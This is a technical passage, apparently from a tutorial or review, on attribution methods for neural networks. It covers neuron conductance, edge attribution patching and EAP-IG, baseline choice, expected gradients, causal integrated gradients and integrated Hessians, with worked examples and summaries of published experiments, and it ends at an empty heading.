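| Isolated path from the start | One activation | The other activation, at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated path at the end | One activation | The other activation, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron conductance | The input, and all activations with it | Only the weights | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Joint interpolation of one layer | All activations in the layer | The input and earlier layers | ½ | ½ | 1 |
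| EAP-IG | The input, and all activations with it | The weights, and the shift that multiplies each slope | ⅓ | ½ | ⅚ |

### Neuron conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a hidden neuron as the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through it. For a neuron y, the formula is

Cond(y) = Σᵢ δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

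The first derivative measures how the output responds to the neuron, and the second measures how the neuron responds to input i. Both change along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Each input moves at the constant speed δᵢ, so the sum of δᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ over all inputs is the speed y′(α) at which the neuron itself moves. This leaves

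Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × y′(α) dα

which is the formula for a path method, with hidden activations in place of inputs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, used the same idea to train image classifiers whose attributions stay stable when the image changes slightly. In their terms, a path through the inputs induces a curve in every hidden layer.

In the example, a₁ moves at speed 1 and its slope is a₂ = α², which gives ⅓. a₂ moves at speed 2α and its slope is a₁ = α, which gives ⅔. The speed also affects the score's sign. An older measure, internal influence, averages the slope alone. If a neuron y = −x feeds directly into the output, the output falls by 1 as x rises from 0 to 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that its internal influence is +1.

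The conductances in a layer still satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the whole change in output, if the inputs affect the output only through that layer. The proof uses the chain rule to split the derivative with respect to each input into a sum over the layer's neurons, and that sum would omit any path around the layer. In a language model, the residual stream carries information past every attention head and MLP, so the heads of one layer don't satisfy the condition, but the full residual stream between two layers does.

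Experiments confirm that a complete set of scores need not predict the effects of single replacements well. Dhamdhere and colleagues disabled an image classifier's filters one at a time on 100 photographs. (A filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image.) The resulting drops in the predicted label's score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the product of gradient and activation. The filters with high conductance clearly mattered, since disabling an average of 3.7 of them was enough to change the prediction. The researchers considered the product's higher correlation an artifact, because disabling one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. But if the exact effect is the standard, that similarity is a real advantage. The test also put conductance at a slight disadvantage, because it switched filters off instead of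 returning them to their baseline values.

Shrikumar and colleagues avoided that problem with a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their baseline activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean absolute error of conductance was 255.5 with 10 steps and 255.7 with 100. Gradient times shift, which doesn't use an integral, had an error of 255.3. More steps approximate the integral more closely, but the integral follows a path along which all neurons change. The sum of the scores is guaranteed to equal the effect of resetting neurons only when the whole layer is reset.

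### Interpolating activations layer by layer

We can also overwrite the activations themselves instead of moving the inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. One of their examples pairs the prompt "The teacher" with "The teachers", and M is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each feature, they evaluated the gradient of M at 10 points on the straight line between the feature's activations on the two prompts, and multiplied the result by the difference between those activations. (Their published formula sums the gradients without dividing by 10, which would make the scores about ten times too large.) For tasks without a second prompt, they moved the activation to zero.

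As written for one feature, this is an isolated path, so the score converges to the exact effect. But each part of the model has 64 times as many features as its activation has dimensions, and running separate passes for every feature would be slower than activation patching. Marks and colleagues therefore let components share passes if none of them depends on another. They state that the extra computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the network, which implies that all features in the same part of a layer move at once. The path is then joint within that part, and each score includes half of the feature's interactions with the other features there.

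Everything before the chosen part of the layer stays at its original values, and everything after it responds to the change. Completeness holds because the activations move in a straight line, but the total differs from conductance's: the scores add up to the effect of replacing that part of the layer as a whole. This effect equals the full difference between the two prompts only for the complete residual stream. The total must also include an error term for what the features fail to capture, which is 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues treat this error as a separate component. Adding scores from different layers would make no sense, because it would count the same information once for every layer it passes through.

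The method has to go layer by layer because overwriting an activation v cuts off any influence that an earlier activation u has through v. The gradient for u then misses that influence. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a shortcut in the AutoCircuit software that blends each component's current output with its baseline output, in all layers at once. This preserves u's influence through v, but the blending accumulates. Suppose that one component simply copies another. At the halfway point, the first has moved halfway to its baseline value. The second receives this half-changed value and blends it with the baseline again, so it has moved three quarters of the way.

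### Edge attribution patching and EAP-IG

The remaining version scores connections instead of components. Every component in a language model reads the sum of the outputs of earlier components. A connection, or edge, is the contribution of one sender u to the input of one receiver v. Patching an edge replaces only this contribution, so all other receivers still get the sender's original output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output.

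Edge attribution patching (EAP) is the linear estimate for an edge:

EAP(u→v) = (aᵤ′ − aᵤ)·∇ᵥL

Here aᵤ and aᵤ′ are the sender's outputs on the original and baseline prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the receiver's input, on the original prompt. The loss is usually −M, so a positive score means patching the edge should lower M. Since the receiver's input is a sum of the senders' outputs, the gradient is the same for every sender, and one gradient per receiver is enough to score all the edges that lead to it.

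Hanna and colleagues recognised that EAP has the weakness of plain gradients: if the loss is flat at the original prompt, an important edge scores near zero. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over mixtures of the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (aᵤ′ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aᵤ′ − aᵤ | The shift of the sender: its output on the baseline prompt minus its output on the original prompt |
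| e and e′ | The token embeddings of the original and the baseline prompt, meaning the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer |
| e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) | A mixture of the two prompts, which is the original prompt when k = m |
| ∇ᵥL(…) | The gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input when the model runs on this mixture |
| m | The number of mixtures, 5 in the experiments of Hanna and colleagues |

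In the indirect-object task, the name-swapped prompt differs from the original in one token. With m = 5 and k = 3, the embedding at that position is 60% "John" and 40% "Mary", which corresponds to no word. The other embeddings stay the same, and the model computes every later activation from these embeddings. The method overwrites no activations, so all edges can share the same passes. With m = 1, the only input is the original prompt, and the method reduces to EAP.

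The same idea works for components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored heads, MLP blocks and single neurons by taking the gradient with respect to the component's own activation. Their five mixtures include the baseline prompt but not the original, whereas those of Hanna and colleagues include the original but not the baseline. The choice makes no difference in the limit of many points, but it can matter with only five. For a³ between 1 and 2, five points give 6.12 if they include the start but not the end, and 7.92 if they include the end but not the start. Comparing published scores also requires care with names, because *MIB* uses "EAP-IG-inputs" for interpolating embeddings and "EAP-IG-activations" for interpolating activations, the method that Marks and colleagues introduced.

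### Why EAP-IG can lose completeness

When the embeddings move in a straight line, the activations generally don't. They speed up, slow down or turn back, depending on the layers in between. Conductance takes this into account by multiplying each slope by the activation's speed at the same point. EAP-IG averages the slopes first and then multiplies by the whole shift, which is the average speed. The two results differ by the covariance between slope and speed:

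average of (slope × speed) = average slope × shift + covariance

In the product example, a₁ moves at a constant speed, so both methods give it ⅓. But a₂ moves fastest near the end of the path, where its slope is also steepest. Conductance gives it ⅔, while EAP-IG gives it ½ because it weights all parts of the path equally. EAP-IG's scores therefore add up to ⅚ although M rises by 1, and using more mixtures would not correct this. EAP-IG would be complete if every activation moved at a constant speed, or if the layer's covariances between speed and slope summed to zero.

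A simple change to EAP-IG would also restore it. The method would multiply the gradient at each point by the change in the component's activation since the previous point, as Shrikumar and colleagues do for neurons in their program for conductance. EAP-IG's passes already produce nearly all the activations this requires. Summed over all points and every component of a layer that satisfies the condition for conductance, these products would converge to the whole change in output.

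Whether this would be an improvement depends on what the scores are for. Suppose that a₁ = x(1 − x) and a₂ = x, again with M = a₁a₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, a₁ rises and then returns to 0, so replacing its activation at one end with its activation at the other has no effect. EAP-IG lacks completeness, but it matches this exact effect by giving a₁ a score of 0, because the shift in a₁ is 0. Conductance satisfies completeness but gives a₁ a score of −⅙, because a₁ rises while a₂ is small and falls while a₂ is large.

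Neither method converges to the exact effect in general, because both take their gradients from a joint path. An isolated path for an edge would change only the sender's contribution to one receiver, but the mixture in EAP-IG also changes the receiver's other inputs and everything else in the network that depends on the differing tokens. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate patching effects more accurately than EAP, so its usefulness for finding circuits has to come from something other than precise estimates.

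### KL divergence and the zero gradient

The logit difference requires a right and a wrong answer, which many tasks don't have. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more general metric, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those on the original prompt. It works with activation patching on any task, but not with EAP. The divergence is zero on the original prompt, which is its minimum because it can't be negative. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

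Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. Let p be the probability of the first token on the original prompt and q its probability after a change. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to the logit difference is then q − p. If p is 90% and replacing one component lowers the probability to 10%, the logit difference falls from 2.2 to −2.2 and the divergence rises from 0 to 1.76. The linear estimate of this effect is 0, because q equals p before the change and the slope there is 0. If the logit difference moves in a straight line, the slope goes from 0 to −0.8 and averages −0.4. Multiplying this average by the shift of −4.4 gives 1.76, the exact effect.

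EAP-IG works with this metric for the same reason. The gradient is zero on the original prompt, but that is only the last of the mixtures EAP-IG uses. On the others, the probabilities differ from those on the original prompt, so the gradient is generally nonzero and the edges get different scores.

The difference between joint and isolated paths also matters more when the metric is the divergence. Its gradient is zero at the original prompt, so the first-order term of every exact effect disappears, leaving terms of the same order as the interactions. Suppose two components in one layer determine the logit difference, and replacing one raises it by 2 while replacing the other lowers it by 2. Either replacement alone changes the probabilities, so both components have a positive exact effect on the divergence. If they move together at the same rate, their contributions cancel at every point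 of the path, so the probabilities never change, the gradient stays at zero, and both components get a score of zero.

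## How much do input attributions depend on the baseline and the path?

In a patching experiment, the two prompts determine both ends of a component's path. A researcher explaining a single photograph or text has only one end and must choose the other, the baseline. Sarpong and Commey reduce this choice to the question "Compared to what?" Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the outputs at the two ends, so every score describes a comparison with the baseline.

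Take F = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 1), where the output is 2. The table shows the scores for four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | ½ | 1½ | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The output is 0 at three of these baselines, so the total to divide is the same, yet the score of x₂ ranges from 0 to 1½. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ scores zero because it already has its baseline value, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0. The black pixels of the blackbird scored zero for the same reason. With the baseline (3, 1), the score of x₁ is negative because its value, 2, is less than its baseline value, 3. All four pairs of scores are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

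Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any input that equals its baseline, even if the network needs that input. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-built network that detects molecules with both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. The network represents each atom as a short vector, and the vector for oxygen is all zeros, so the usual zero baseline is identical to an oxygen atom. Integrated gradients therefore gave the oxygen zero attribution, although the network can't detect the double bond without it.

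A different baseline for the vectors might correct this. It would probably not help the atom next to the fluorine, which also received no credit. The network's result depends on some atom being in that place, but the atom's own features add nothing to it. Integrated gradients did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of the 9,999 molecules tested.

### Baselines for images and text

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists several baselines for language models, including zero embeddings and random text. Sarpong and Commey add options such as a blurred image or the average of the data, but each of these baselines has its own weakness.

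| Baseline | What it stands for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | No light | Dark pixels score close to zero, even if they matter |
| Blurred image | The same picture without fine detail | Areas that were already smooth score close to zero |
| Zero embedding | No word | The vector belongs to no token, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary |
| Padding or mask token | An empty or hidden position | Some models never saw such a token in training |
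| Average over the training data | A typical value for each input | An average of many photographs or words is neither a photograph nor a word |
| Random text or a training example | Unrelated but real content | The scores change with the example |
| Counterfactual prompt | One specific alternative | Words that the two prompts share score zero |

GPT-2, for example, has no padding or mask token, so a researcher who adds one gives the model a vector it was never trained on.

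A counterfactual prompt avoids artificial inputs at both ends of the path, but it can make input attribution trivial. In the indirect-object task, integrated gradients must give the second "John" the entire difference of about 7 logits, because no other word changes. Two forward passes would give the same number, so counterfactual prompts are more useful for attributing the change to components. With a baseline of zero embeddings, every word can receive a score, but the scores then sum to the difference between 3.56 and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" on a blank prompt, and that difference has no clear meaning.

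### Averaging over many baselines

Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients in 2021 to avoid relying on a single baseline. The method draws baselines x′ from a distribution D, usually the training data, and averages their integrated gradients:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E averages over baselines x′ drawn from D and over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A program can draw a new baseline and a new α for every pass, so 100 passes can cover 100 baselines, with one point on each line. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that one point per baseline works well because the shift, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is known exactly and doesn't change along the line.

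Averaging changes the total of the scores to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. It also makes zeros less arbitrary, since an input no longer scores zero just because it matches one of the baselines. In the example above, if half of the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (0, 1), x₁ scores 1½ and x₂ scores ½.

However, scores from different baselines can cancel. x₁ scores 2 from the baseline (0, 1) and −2 from (4, 1). If these two baselines are equally common, its expected gradient is zero, even though x₁ changed the output in both comparisons. Zero is a reasonable measure of how this input differs from a typical one, since its x₁ value of 2 is midway between 0 and 4, but it does not mean that the model ignores x₁.

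Expected gradients average the scores from many baselines, which can give a different result from using the average input as a single baseline. For F = x² at x = 1, the baselines −1 and 1 both give x a score of 0, because F equals 1 at the input and at both baselines. The average of these baselines is 0, which gives x a score of 1. Expected gradients replace the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, which still needs to be justified.

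### Points that no real input reaches

Even with a sensible baseline, the straight line runs through points that resemble nothing in the training data. WOMBAT, a set of 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, such as a particular chain of atoms, shows how much this can matter. Matuszek and colleagues set all the weights by hand and found no errors when they tested each network on molecules with its pattern and on more than 5 million without it. They therefore know which atoms each network uses, so a wrong score must come from the attribution method.

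The zero baseline also has an unusually clear meaning here, because an atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive signals in these networks, exactly as if it were absent.

Matuszek and colleagues checked whether each method ranked all atoms of the pattern above all other atoms. On 11 of the 14 networks, integrated gradients did so for every molecule tested. Plain gradients did no better than chance, because the output is saturated whenever the pattern is present. These results are for networks whose final step combines the signals of all atoms smoothly. When the final step took the maximum over atoms instead, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly on only one network. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, the gradient of a maximum reaches only one of the two copies.

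The smooth version failed most often on a pattern around a nitrogen atom, where about 15% of the rankings contained an error. The network has one branch for nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbours and another for those with four. Suppose a nitrogen atom has four, and one of them isn't part of the pattern. Removing that carbon activates the three-carbon branch instead, so the prediction remains 1. But at partial strength, which no atom in a real molecule has, the carbon suppresses the three-carbon branch without fully activating the other, and the prediction drops to 0.

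On the path of integrated gradients, every atom and bond has partial strength α. A signal between two atoms is the product of three such quantities (the sender, the receiver and the bond), so it has strength α³. The detector for four carbon neighbours adds up four signals and subtracts 3:

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The signal is zero until α reaches about 0.91 and then rises to 1. During the rise, slightly increasing the input for any of the four carbons strengthens the signal, even for the carbon outside the pattern. The gradient for that carbon spikes near α = 0.98. In one molecule, this brief spike gave the carbon a higher score than two atoms in the pattern, although removing it would change nothing.

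The same problem weakens the protection that implementation invariance offers. For a pattern consisting of a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double-bonded oxygen and another neighbour, Matuszek and colleagues built a second network with six layers instead of one. Four of the added layers copy signals forward, but each copy also depends on the features of neighbouring atoms. The two networks make the same predictions for real molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule with the original network, but in only 7.60% of molecules with the longer one. This doesn't violate the axiom, which only covers networks that give the same outputs for all possible inputs, because these two give different outputs for the scaled-down molecules along the path.

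The errors in the longer network were mostly small. On average, an atom in the pattern still outranked an atom outside it 97% of the time. Matuszek and colleagues stress that hand-built networks cannot show how often such failures occur in trained ones.

Several methods replace the straight line to avoid unrealistic points or noisy gradients:

- Blur integrated gradients start from a blurred image and sharpen it step by step.
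- Guided integrated gradients choose a path that avoids regions where the output is very steep.
- IG², from 2024, follows the model's own gradient.
- Uniform discretized integrated gradients, also from 2024, keep the path for a text close to the embeddings of real words.

According to the Bau Lab, a path that stays near word embeddings performs better than a straight line on sentiment and question-answering tasks. But a sequence of real words can still be nonsense, so such a path doesn't guarantee familiar inputs.

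Shapley sampling switches inputs fully on or off, so it never creates a partial atom, but this doesn't guarantee correct scores either. On the nitrogen pattern, it ranked an atom in the pattern above one outside it 97.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for integrated gradients. The comparison is rough because Shapley sampling was practical for only 100 molecules with the pattern.

### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

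Integrated gradients cannot answer some questions, whatever the baseline or path. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in 2024 for all methods that are both complete and linear, which also include Shapley values. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring a model's local counterfactual behaviour, meaning how its output would respond to changes near the input. The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough, a condition neural networks easily meet.

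A small construction shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

F₁(x) = x

F₂(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so by completeness the score is 1 in each case. However, a slight increase in x would raise F₁ and lower F₂. At x = 1, the slope of F₁ is 1 and the slope of F₂ is −2. At x = 1.1, F₁ has risen to 1.1 and F₂ has fallen to 0.77.

Someone who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart, so they answer "it rises" with the same probability p for both. That answer is right for F₁ and wrong for F₂. They therefore detect true increases as often as they raise false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

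Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs. The difference between the two models is 3x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1. If we add 3xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) to the output of any network in which input i moves from 0 to 1, then by linearity the new scores are the old ones plus the scores for the added term. Integrated gradients gives the added term scores of zero, because the term depends only on xᵢ and has the same value at both ends. So every score stays the same, while the slope for xᵢ at the input falls by 3. Other multiples of the term would produce any slope we choose, and for another baseline we could pick a term that is zero there instead of at 0.

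The theorem is consistent with the result that integrated gradients equal the exact effect on an isolated path. That result is about returning an input to its baseline value, and returning x to 0 does lower both outputs by exactly 1. The scores give no information about the outputs at other values of x, because the total change doesn't determine those outputs.

Arora and colleagues reply that a method can be fitted to the question. Their method learns an order of importance for components by minimising a loss that the researcher chooses. The theorem doesn't cover it, since an order has no total to preserve. More importantly, Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend methods that directly optimise the task. The construction above requires no training, because the plain gradient at the input measures the effect of a slight increase, even though saturation makes it a poor guide to the total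 change. However, scores from a method fitted to one question may not apply to another.

### When inputs cause one another

The methods so far give an input credit only for its direct effect on the network. In many datasets, though, some inputs cause others. For example, transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. If a network makes its prediction from the activity of a gene that a transcription factor controls, integrated gradients give the gene all the credit and the transcription factor none. A biologist looking for the cause may want the credit to go to the transcription factor instead.

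Michiels and colleagues developed causal integrated gradients for this purpose. They split each input into a part predicted from its causes and a remainder:

xᵢ = cᵢ(causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ(α)

Suppose that F = x₂, that x₁ causes x₂, and that c₂ = 2x₁. As the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₂ rises by 3, of which x₁ explains 2. Standard integrated gradients give 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version applies the chain rule once more to the movement of x₂:

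dx₂/dα = ∂c₂/∂x₁ × dx₁/dα + dh₂/dα = 2 + 1

It credits x₁ with the 2 as an indirect effect and x₂ with the 1 as a direct effect, and the scores still add up to 3.

The causal version moves the inputs through the same points on the straight line and changes only how credit for their movement is assigned, although Michiels and colleagues describe it as routing the path along the causal graph. It therefore does not avoid unrealistic points between the baseline and the input.

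The method needs a causal graph without loops that shows which inputs cause which. A separate model learns to predict each input from its causes, and the method assumes that the input is the sum of this prediction and a remainder. The version of the model used in the experiments ignores interactions between causes. If the graph omits a common cause of several inputs, its influence ends up in their remainders, so the inputs get credit that belongs to the omitted cause.

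The scores also violate the dummy axiom by design. In the example, x₁ scores 2 although the network never uses it. Michiels and colleagues call their method "true to the data rather than to the model" and do not recommend it for debugging a model.

They first tested it on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and known causal relations. They compared each input's attribution with the effect of changing that input from its baseline value to its actual value and letting the inputs that depend on it respond. For inputs that don't depend on other inputs, causal integrated gradients ranked these effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes, and standard integrated gradients did much worse.

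This test favours the causal method, because standard integrated gradients aren't designed to measure effects that run through other inputs. The explained model was also linear, so its slopes were the same everywhere on the path. The experiment therefore tests how the method redistributes credit, but not how well it works on a complicated network.

A simulation of developing cells was harder. It had about 2,400 genes after filtering, and a neural network predicted how far each cell had developed. Each method received a score for how well it found the transcription factors that drive the simulation, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. The best causal variant scored 97.76. It also ranked the right transcription factors significantly above other genes in all six transitions between cell states. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, did so in two transitions,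 and standard integrated gradients did so in none.

The method had been given the simulation's true causal graph, so Michiels and colleagues also tested it with errors in the part that links the driving transcription factors. Adding false arrows, equal to 25% of the true ones, lowered the score only to 96.38, and removing 25% of the arrows lowered it to 93.31. Reversing 25% lowered it much further, to 78.58. An incomplete graph may therefore be good enough, but one with arrows in the wrong direction can give misleading results.

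No one knows the full graph for real cells, so the researchers took an approximate one from a database of gene regulation. They trained a network on 6,941 genes to recognise cells exposed to interferon-β, a signal that triggers an immune response. The causal method ranked transcription factors that respond to the signal higher than competing methods did. But depending on the cell type, only 34–52% of its ten highest-ranked genes had clearly changed their activity, compared with 94–100% for standard integrated gradients. The standard method thus finds the genes that change most, while the causal method finds genes that may have caused those changes.

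### Tests on language models

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers don't know which words a trained language model used to make a prediction, so they have to judge the methods indirectly.

Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones tests only whether the attribution scores depend on the weights. The scores should change, since the network has lost everything it learned. According to the Bau Lab, integrated gradients pass this test, while guided backpropagation produces similar pictures for trained and random networks.

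Another test, called ROAR, removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrains the network, so that damaged images are no longer unfamiliar to it. In this test, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But the retrained network may rely on different pixels, so ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels contained, which may differ from what the original network used.

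*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for language models in which the correct attribution is partly known. Each of the 2,000 prompts contains a passage from a story, a scientific passage, and a question that the scientific passage answers. A good method should give high scores to the relevant words of the scientific passage and low scores to the story. The test score is the relevant words' share of the attribution minus the story's share. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so it gave more weight to the story than to the relevant words.

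The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Pramanik and colleagues state that the shares in a passage add up to 1, so no method can score above 1. Yet their method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and four others scored above 2, so the published definition can't have produced these numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled the relevant words, although parts of the paper describe the labels as human annotations.

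The same researchers altered the input words according to their attribution scores and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. On a task about related words separated by distracting sentences, integrated gradients scored 1.87 with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), coming third of ten methods, and 0.13 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, coming eighth. HETA scored 10.3 and 9.9 with the same two models. One of HETA's three ingredients is the change in the model's prediction when a word is masked, which is close to what this test measures. Its lead may therefore come partly from measuring each word's effect directly, which requires an extra forward pass per word.

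## How do integrated Hessians measure interactions?

Integrated gradients give the inputs of an AND gate and an OR gate the same scores, so they don't show whether both inputs are required or either one is enough. To distinguish these cases, we need a score for the pair. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) obtains one by treating each input's integrated gradient as a model and applying integrated gradients to it.

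### Attributing an attribution

An integrated gradient changes when the input changes, so it is a function of x. With a fixed baseline x′, it is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For F = x₁x₂ and the baseline (0, 0), for example, IG₁ = ½x₁x₂. This function has slopes too, so we can calculate its integrated gradients along the same straight line. The integrated Hessian of inputs i and j is the part of IGᵢ that belongs to input j:

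Γᵢⱼ = δⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ (x′ + βδ) dβ

As before, δ is the shift from baseline to input, and β is the fraction of the way covered in the second integration.

If i and j are different, xⱼ appears only inside the integral for IGᵢ. Raising xⱼ by one unit raises the point at fraction α of the line by only α units, so the derivative contains a factor α:

∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

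The second integration needs this slope at x′ + βδ, where input i has covered only the fraction β of its shift. The factor in front of the integral becomes βδᵢ, and the point inside it becomes x′ + αβδ. This gives the formula for two different inputs:

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβδ) dα dβ

When an input is paired with itself, xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of the integral. The product rule then adds a term that contains the ordinary slope:

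Γᵢᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + αβδ) dα dβ + δᵢ² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ² (x′ + αβδ) dα dβ

Janizek and colleagues call Γᵢⱼ the interaction between two inputs and Γᵢᵢ the main effect of input i.

All the entries together add up to the change in output. At the baseline, every integrated gradient is zero because every shift is zero. Completeness of integrated gradients, applied to the function IGᵢ, therefore gives

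Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ = IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x′) = IGᵢ(x)

so each row of the matrix adds up to the integrated gradient of one input. Summing over the rows gives F(x) − F(x′). Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness. It also follows that if an input interacts with no other, its main effect equals its integrated gradient.

Most of the other axioms carry over. The scores are linear in F and depend only on the function a network computes. If only two inputs differ from the baseline, their main effects and their interaction account for the whole change in output. If the second derivatives of F are continuous, the order of differentiation does not matter, so the matrix is symmetric (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ).

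### One integral instead of two

The double integral looks as if it covered a two-dimensional region, but α and β enter F only through their product. Every point x′ + αβδ lies on the straight line that integrated gradients already use. If we set t = αβ and hold β fixed, t runs from 0 to β and dα = dt/β. For any function h, exchanging the order of integration then gives

∫₀¹∫₀¹ h(αβ) dα dβ = ∫₀¹ h(t) ∫ₜ¹ (1/β) dβ dt = ∫₀¹ h(t) × (−ln t) dt

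The two formulas therefore reduce to

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ × ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + tδ) dt

Γᵢᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ (−ln t) ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + tδ) dt + δᵢ² × ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) ∂²F/∂xᵢ² (x′ + tδ) dt

The weight on second derivatives, −t ln t, is zero at both ends of the path, peaks at t = 1/e (about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input), and integrates to ¼. The weight on slopes, −ln t, integrates to 1 and falls steadily along the path, with 85% of it in the first half. So the main effect depends mostly on how the model behaves near the baseline.

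This form also shows why the main effect needs its first-order part. The second-order parts of row i add up to δᵢ times the integral of −t ln t multiplied by the rate at which the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ changes along the path. Integration by parts turns this into δᵢ times the integral of the slope with weight 1 + ln t. The first-order part has weight −ln t, so the two weights add up to 1, the weight that integrated gradients use, and the whole row sums to the integrated gradients attribution for feature i.

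### Where a pure interaction ends up

Take F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both ¼. The second derivative with respect to x₁ alone is zero, but the slope for x₁ is t at fraction t of the way, and

Γ₁₁ = ∫₀¹ (−ln t) × t dt = ¼

By symmetry, Γ₂₂ is also ¼. We could have found this without an integral, because IG₁ is ½x₁x₂ and integrated gradients divide any multiple of a product equally between its two factors.

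The four entries add up to 1, as they should. But the two entries for the pair contain only half of the change, although neither input changes the output on its own. The other half goes into the "main effects" through the slopes in the first-order part. The slope for x₁, for example, rises along the path only because x₂ is moving too.

The same happens with other logical functions. In the table, the pair score is Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁, and the interaction is the change in output when both inputs change minus the changes in output when each input changes alone. XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

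| Function, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Integrated gradient of each input | Main effect of each input | Pair score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | ½ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ½ | ¾ | −½ | −1 |
| XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | ½ | −1 | −2 |

Integrated Hessians separate the AND gate from the OR gate, and the pair score has the right sign each time. Its size is half the interaction in all three rows because these functions have constant second derivatives. For other functions, the fraction varies.

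*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the fraction for products of powers. If input i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to m, the pair score of i and j is 2mᵢmⱼ/m² times the product's value, and the main effect of i is mᵢ²/m² times that value. With only two inputs, the pair score is at most half the product's value. For x₁x₂², it is 4/9. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it is about 2%, while 98% counts as the main effect of x₁, even though x₁ has no effect when x₂ is zero.

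### Is this a defect?

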